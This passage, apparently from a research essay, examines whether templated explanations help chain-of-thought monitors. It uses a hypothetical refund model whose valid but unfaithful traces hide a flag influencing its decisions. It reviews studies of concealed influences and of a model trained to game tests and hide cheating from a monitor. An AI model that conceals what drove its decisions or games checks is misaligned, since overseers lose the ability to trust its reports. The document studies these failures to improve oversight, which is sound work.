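The 6.7-point loss in the fourth row may come from the web text rather than the explanations, since Guo and colleagues did not test the two separately. Verbalization fine-tuning initially lowered the score by three points. After reinforcement learning with the faulty reward, the fine-tuned model got 63% of plain questions right, compared with 65% for the model that had skipped fine-tuning.

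The last row is from Liu and colleagues, who designed a training objective around their measure of dependence between steps. It rewards the model for predicting each step from all the earlier steps, as usual, and also from only those that logically support it. The objective did not reduce accuracy, but it barely reduced unfaithfulness, which was 19.7% compared with 19.8% after standard fine-tuning. Also removing steps that did not lead to the answer lowered unfaithfulness to 18.3%, still higher than before fine-tuning.

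The loss in performance seems to depend on what the model has to change. A model trained to report a cue's influence can go on answering as before, since only its explanation has to change. LIFT and the selection method by Ley and colleagues favour traces that the answer depends on, which is a disadvantage for a model that can answer correctly without them. In the refund decision, for example, a model that compares 41 with 30 internally would have to rely on its written comparison instead, and one wrongly copied number could then change the decision.

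## Do uniform explanations help or hinder a monitor?

A fixed format puts each claim in a known place, so a monitoring program can check thousands of traces and pick out any that depart from the pattern. But it also limits what a trace can include. The refund template, for example, has no slot for the customer's flag.

### How researchers measure monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations of monitorability, covering 24 test environments. They are of three types:

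- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell from the trace why the model's behaviour changed.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that researchers can measure independently, such as cheating on a programming task, and ask whether the monitor can predict it.

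For the refund model, an intervention test could add the flag to a customer's record. A process test would need an independent way to tell whether the model compared the dates or looked up the flag. An outcome-property test could have the monitor identify which refusals break the shop's policy.

The usual score for intervention tests combines detection and false alarms. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set it out in full. X is 1 if the cue is present, Y is 1 if the model gives the answer that the cue favours, and Z is 1 if the monitor concludes that the cue influenced the answer:

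```
effect       = P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0)
share caused = effect / P(Y=1 | X=1)
detection    = min(1, P(Z=1 | X=1, Y=1) / share caused)
g-mean²      = detection × √( P(Z=0 | X=0) × P(Z=0 | X=1, Y=0) )
```

Suppose the model refuses 80% of a set of on-time orders when the customer has the flag and 20%, by mistake, when the customer does not. The effect is 0.60, so the flag caused at least 0.60/0.80 = 75% of the refusals of flagged customers. If the monitor attributes 60% of all refusals of flagged customers to the flag, its detection rate is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. If it also correctly clears 90% of the cases in each of the two comparison groups, its score is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A monitor that always or never suspects the flag scores 0. But nobody knows which refusals the flag caused, so we can't tell from the score whether the monitor picked the right ones.

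In almost every setting OpenAI evaluated, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. The results varied by topic, and monitorability was very low on one test of whether a model adjusts its moral judgements to please the user.

A monitor needs more than a good score on such tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold, including that complex reasoning requires a written trace. A model can compare two numbers without writing anything, so the shop can't rely on that condition for refund decisions.

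### What a fixed form makes easy to check

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out that a monitor checking only conclusions will pass a bad argument whenever the conclusion looks acceptable. A fixed form, like that of the chess explanations used by Kim and colleagues, makes it easier to check the argument too.

Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tried a looser form in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning as named steps, each with inputs and outputs, in a Python-like notation. The names come from a limited vocabulary, but the model chooses which steps to take and in what order.

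In one task, the model read a patient's notes and applied a list of rules to calculate a medical score. A program could then compare the number of rules on the list with the number of steps that applied one. The numbers didn't match in 14% of traces, and only 21% of these ended in the right answer, compared with 47% of the others. In a similar task with formulas instead of rules, the program found incorrect arithmetic in 49% of traces, but these were as likely as the others to end in the right answer. The program counted any inexact result as an error, while the scoring of answers allowed small deviations.

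Leng and colleagues also tested whether unusual traces are more likely to be wrong. They reduced each trace to its sequence of step names and estimated how probable that sequence was. With one of their statistical models, 97% of answers were right in the most typical third of traces on the formula task, compared with 72% in the least typical third. But when they tried the method on Claude Sonnet 3.5, the more typical traces were somewhat less accurate on the rule task, though not significantly.

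This second kind of check would be useless for the refund template, because every explanation has the same steps in the same order. A format that fixes the vocabulary but not the sequence of steps gives a monitor more information, because a trace can depart from the usual pattern without breaking the format.

Both checks look for faulty reasoning, but a hidden influence may not produce any. A developer who suspects a particular influence can add a slot for it. *ReFIne* (2025), a method for training models to reason in a structured format, goes further by requiring a model to list at the start everything it uses in its derivation. The paper presents this list as an aid to faithfulness, but a model could learn to fill it with suitable material and still use something else.

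### A thousand refund decisions

Suppose the shop's model makes 1,000 decisions, 150 of them about customers with the flag. In 50 of those 150, the model refuses because of the flag. It decides the other 950 cases, including the remaining 100 with flagged customers, by comparing the dates. Of the 50 orders refused because of the flag, 30 are late, so the policy would refuse them too, and 20 are within the limit.

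The shop could have trained the model on the original template, on a template with an extra slot for the flag's effect, or on free text. With the original template, the model never mentions the flag. With the extra slot, suppose it reports the flag's effect truthfully in 60% of the 50 cases. For free text, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) provides a rough guide. In its tests of open-weight reasoning models, 11.8% of the responses influenced by a misleading hint acknowledged the hint in neither the reasoning nor the answer, so about 88% acknowledged it in at least one of them.

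| Explanation | Late orders where the trace names the flag (of 30) | On-time orders where it does (of 20) | Total (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template without a slot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Template with a slot | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Free text | 26 | 18 | 44 |

A program that checks the decisions against the policy will also find all 20 on-time refusals, which raises the totals to 20, 38 and 46. It doesn't need a trace, because the order's age and the decision show that the refusal was wrong.

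A validity checker passes all 30 late orders, however, because with the original template each of their traces is true and agrees with the policy. The checker has no information about what determined the decision, so it would pass any trace that is valid but unfaithful. In a task with no policy to check decisions against, such as choosing between similar job applicants, a program might not find the other 20 either.

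The advantage of free text depends on what the monitor can read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found that the answer shown to the user left out 55.4% of the acknowledgements in the reasoning. A monitor that reads only the answer might therefore find about 20 of the 50 cases, fewer than with the slot. Some acknowledgements may also be passing mentions, and Young showed that the measured rate depends heavily on whether a judge counts them.

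So far, the model's only errors with the extra slot have been omissions. If the slot is also right for only 60% of the 100 flagged customers whose decisions depended on the dates, the model will wrongly report that the flag influenced the other 40 decisions. Then 40 of its 70 reports of the flag's influence will be false.

A model could also fill the slot by copying the flag from the record. It would then report an influence for all 150 flagged customers, including all 50 real cases, and correctly report none for 850 of the other 950. Multiplying the share of real cases detected by the share of other cases correctly cleared gives 1.00 × 0.89 = 0.89, compared with 0.60 × 0.96 = 0.57 for the slot that is right 60% of the time. In a test limited to flagged customers, the copied slot scores 0, because it clears none of the 100 customers for whom the flag had no effect, while the other slot scores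 0.36. A good test therefore needs many cases in which the cue is present but has no effect.

The published formula partly deals with this problem by separately scoring the cases in which the model was given the cue but did not follow it. If the model always follows a cue, there are no such cases, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues count the undefined rate as perfect.

The formula would also leave out the 30 late orders, because removing only the flag doesn't change those decisions. Lewis-Lim et al. and Xiong et al. both leave out questions on which the cue has no effect. For this model, their methods would leave out exactly the cases in which a valid trace hides the flag.

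A shop that can't change the template could ask the model afterwards whether the flag mattered. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that follow-up questions made models easier to monitor, especially if the monitor could read both the reply and the reasoning behind it. But a model trained only on the template may answer by repeating it.

Valid steps that play no part in the decision may be common outside refund decisions too. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* checked at each step of a trace whether the model's internal state already pointed to the final answer and whether the answer had appeared in the text. Across nine models and seven sets of questions, the two measures agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches it detected, the internal signal was barely changing while the model went on writing plausible steps. A check of form or validity would pass those steps if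 they were correct.

### Reinforcement learning and narrower reasoning

How often a model discloses an influence depends on its training. OpenAI tracked monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose at first and then changed little. OpenAI notes that these are only two runs and that much larger ones might have a different effect.

In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, tasks with explicit instructions helped even late in training. Adding a stage of these tasks after general training raised Qwen3-4B's highest score from 0.54 to 0.64, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's from 0.42 to 0.57. The extra stage also made total training longer, but longer training alone usually brought little further gain.

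Getting better at tasks did not reliably make the models easier to monitor. The DeepSeek model's average score was 0.21 after training on hard mathematics problems, 0.36 after medium ones, and 0.39 after easy ones.

Xiong and colleagues provide the best evidence that uniformity itself may help a monitor. Versions of a model whose next token was more predictable tended to score higher on monitorability. On medical questions, the correlation between unpredictability and monitorability was −0.82 for the DeepSeek model. They suggest that training may narrow a model's reasoning to fewer patterns, which are easier to monitor.

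This is a correlation across versions of the same models, which also changed in other ways during training, such as attending more to the prompt. In versions with higher scores, the answer often attended less to the reasoning, so the researchers warn that high scores could give a false sense of security.

Predictability alone can't be enough, because a model that always writes the refund template is predictable but never mentions the flag. The models Xiong and colleagues trained were free to mention a hint, and narrower reasoning may have led them to mention it more consistently.

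### Shorter traces

A template also shortens reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to shorten the reasoning traces of three models with four to eight billion parameters. They compared a hard limit on length, a target length stated in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. They measured monitorability and faithfulness separately.

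For faithfulness, they asked other models to predict what the trained model would decide in a similar case, such as another patient or bank customer. The score is the improvement that the trace brings, as a share of the largest possible improvement:

```
gain = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without trace)
       / (1 − accuracy without trace)
```

For Olmo3-7B, an open model, the trace raised accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which is 38% of the largest possible improvement. When the model learned to meet a length target, its traces became about 70% shorter and the gain fell to about 21% of the largest possible improvement. The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training method.

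In most cases where the gain fell, over half of the loss came from the models becoming less consistent rather than from the missing text. Less consistent models are harder to predict even with a perfect explanation. Before this training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After training with a medium length target, it predicted diabetes in 91% of its attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor.

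A template could completely hide such a change. If the refund model began to decide some cases differently, it could keep writing the same three sentences, which would still be valid for late orders.

Monitorability stayed mostly intact when the traces were shorter. In tests of whether a model adapts its advice to the user's known opinions, no model with shortened traces scored more than 0.08 below its original version. Even very short traces tended to mention the user's views, because doing so takes only a sentence.

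Some medical questions included a misleading remark about what colleagues believe or what doctors usually diagnose. On these questions, the shortest length target lowered the score by more than 0.2 for all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. The remark no longer appeared in some models' output. In other models' output, it appeared only as agreeing with the model's own clinical argument, so a search would find it but a reader would not see that it had caused the answer.

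The amount of compression mattered more than the final length. Olmo3-7B with the shortest target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B with the hard limit, but it scored 0.49 on the medical questions, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A short template may therefore be no worse for a monitor than a long one, provided that it keeps the sentence the monitor needs. The template's author decides in advance what to leave out, whereas a model learns this when reinforcement learning shortens its traces.

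### Putting information back

Anwar and colleagues explain why a trace can lose information that a monitor needs yet remain just as useful to the model. Training shapes the trace to help produce a good output, but a monitor uses it for a different purpose. The order's age and the limit are enough to reach the right refund decision, so training on correct decisions doesn't encourage a model to mention the flag.

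They designed a reward for traces that are informative about the output. The model writes several traces and outputs for each prompt. The training program then calculates how probable each output is after its own trace and after each of the other traces:

```
reward = [ log p(output | prompt, own trace)
           − log (average p(output | prompt, trace) over all traces) ]
         / length of the output
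```

Suppose the model writes four traces for one customer. The probability of "refused" is 0.9 after two of them and 0.1 after the other two. The average is 0.5, so a trace of the first kind followed by "refused" earns log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. The method concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalises the model for changing which output follows a given trace, to keep it from developing a private code.

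In one experiment, the researchers first shortened the traces of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On difficult science questions, a language model's rating of the traces' completeness and readability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training with the new reward recovered 56.3% of this loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. However, the rating combines the legibility and coverage scores of Emmons and colleagues, so a trace can score well and still omit an influence on the answer.

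Another experiment tested monitoring more directly, using a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by passing only the tests it could see, and to hide this from a monitor. The new training raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, and the share of honest solutions it wrongly flagged from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the researchers rewarded longer traces instead, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating, so length does not explain the improvement.

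Without the penalty, detection reached 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. Multiplying the detection rate by the share of honest solutions correctly cleared gives this version a higher score, 0.44 against 0.36, but that score doesn't account for how rare cheating is. If 50 of 1,000 solutions involved cheating, this version would catch about 27 of them with 191 false alarms, while the version with the penalty would catch about 19 with 37 false alarms.

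The method would reveal little about the refund model. If the model always writes the same trace and gives the same decision for a given record, each output is as probable after its own trace as after the others, so the reward is zero whether the model uses the dates or the flag. The method needs some variation in what a model writes and decides, and training on one template removes much of that variation.

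### One model at four stages of training

OLMo-3 is an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of its training. Dhoot, a research fellow, compared the original pretrained model with versions after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimization (which trains a model to prefer one of two responses) and after reinforcement learning. Each version answered the same 100 questions 20 times, and each question came with data containing a planted wrong answer.

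The pretrained model followed the planted answer about one time in ten, and supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled this rate. But the fine-tuned model's trace hid the influence in only 43% of the cases in which it followed the planted answer, the lowest share of any version. In about half of the transcripts, the model worked out the right answer, wrote that the planted one was different, and then gave the planted one anyway.

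After preference training, the share of influences that were hidden rose above 50%. The model often altered a calculation or reinterpreted the question so that the planted answer seemed to follow. Reinforcement learning barely changed the hidden share but lowered the rate of following the planted answer to its lowest point. The final version therefore probably had fewer hidden influences in total than the fine-tuned one, although it disclosed a smaller share of its influences.

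If the refund model disclosed the flag as often as the fine-tuned OLMo-3, its free-text explanations would name the flag in about 28 of the 50 cases, slightly fewer than the 30 with the slot. So free text may not reveal more than the slot.

The comparison covers one model family and one kind of planted answer. The pretrained model's high rate of concealment came mostly from endless repetition and other formatting faults, so the improvement after supervised fine-tuning may partly reflect better formatting. The comparison still shows that supervised fine-tuning does not always make a model less transparent, but it did not test templates.

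Light fine-tuning can also make the form of a model's reasoning easier to control. Nishimura-Gasparian found that training on 240 examples raised compliance with unfamiliar instructions about reasoning from 2.9% to 8.8%, but did not test whether this made the models harder to monitor. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) report in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that control over style and additions is mostly associated with better monitorability, while the ability to leave things out is sometimes associated with worse monitorability.

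### What nobody has tested

No published study appears to vary how rigid the training explanations are and then measure how well a monitor detects hidden influences. In the closest study, *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from several documents. Their fullest template has fields for a plan, the documents used, the reasoning and the answer. Other versions leave out the plan, the list of documents or both, and one contains only the answer.

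A language model judged whether each trace was consistent and supported by the documents. Before training, on the hardest set of questions, 58.5% of a seven-billion-parameter model's traces passed with the fullest template, compared with 76.5% with only reasoning and an answer. The judge had fewer connections between fields to check in the simpler template, so the higher pass rate doesn't mean that those traces were more honest. Across four templates and three sets of questions, supervised fine-tuning lowered the pass rate in 8 of 12 cases.

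Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate in all 12 cases. On the hardest questions, the four templates then had pass rates between 82.5% and 84.6%, so the choice of template made little difference. However, the same judge had supplied part of the reward. Liu and colleagues state that their measure concerns the trace itself and does not show whether the trace matches the model's internal computation, so a trace that hid the flag could pass.

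The other studies measure monitorability but use free-form reasoning. The results on shorter traces are probably the most relevant to templates, because they show that a monitor can do well with little text if the text mentions the cue. The link between predictable reasoning and monitorability is harder to apply to templates, since it was found in models that were free to mention anything. Training models to admit cues changes what they disclose, but those experiments did not compare rigid and varied wording. People's preference for templated explanations isn't evidence that the explanations help them detect misconduct.

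The missing experiment would vary the wording separately from the content. A program could generate 10,000 refund decisions by a known rule in which the flag sometimes matters. Researchers would then fine-tune copies of the same pretrained model on six sets of explanations for these decisions:

| Wording | Flag never mentioned | Flag's effect reported truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| One template | Set 1 | Set 2 |
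| 100 templates with the same facts | Set 3 | Set 4 |
| Free text based on the same facts | Set 5 | Set 6 |

The trained models might not follow the program's rule, so the researchers would have to measure when each model uses the flag. For late orders, they would need to change the flag and the date together. The tests should include many flagged customers whose decisions do not depend on the flag. The researchers should tell one monitor about the flag in advance and leave another to discover it from the traces.

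The training data should also contain a second improper influence, such as the price of the item, that none of the explanations mention. This would test whether models that learned to report the flag also report influences they never learned to explain. The researchers could repeat the experiment with a calculation long enough that the model needs its trace, and again after reinforcement learning.

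Fifty influenced decisions would be too few, because a detection rate of 60% would have a standard error of about seven percentage points. With 1,000 influenced decisions, the standard error would be about 1.5 points. Each version would also need several training runs, since two models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

If a monitor detected the flag about equally well in models trained on sets 2, 4 and 6, rigid wording would do little harm for influences the developer had anticipated. The models' mentions of the price would then show whether it does more harm for influences nobody had anticipated. If the models trained on set 6 mentioned the price and those trained on set 2 did not, the template would have made the models less open about influences outside its slots.
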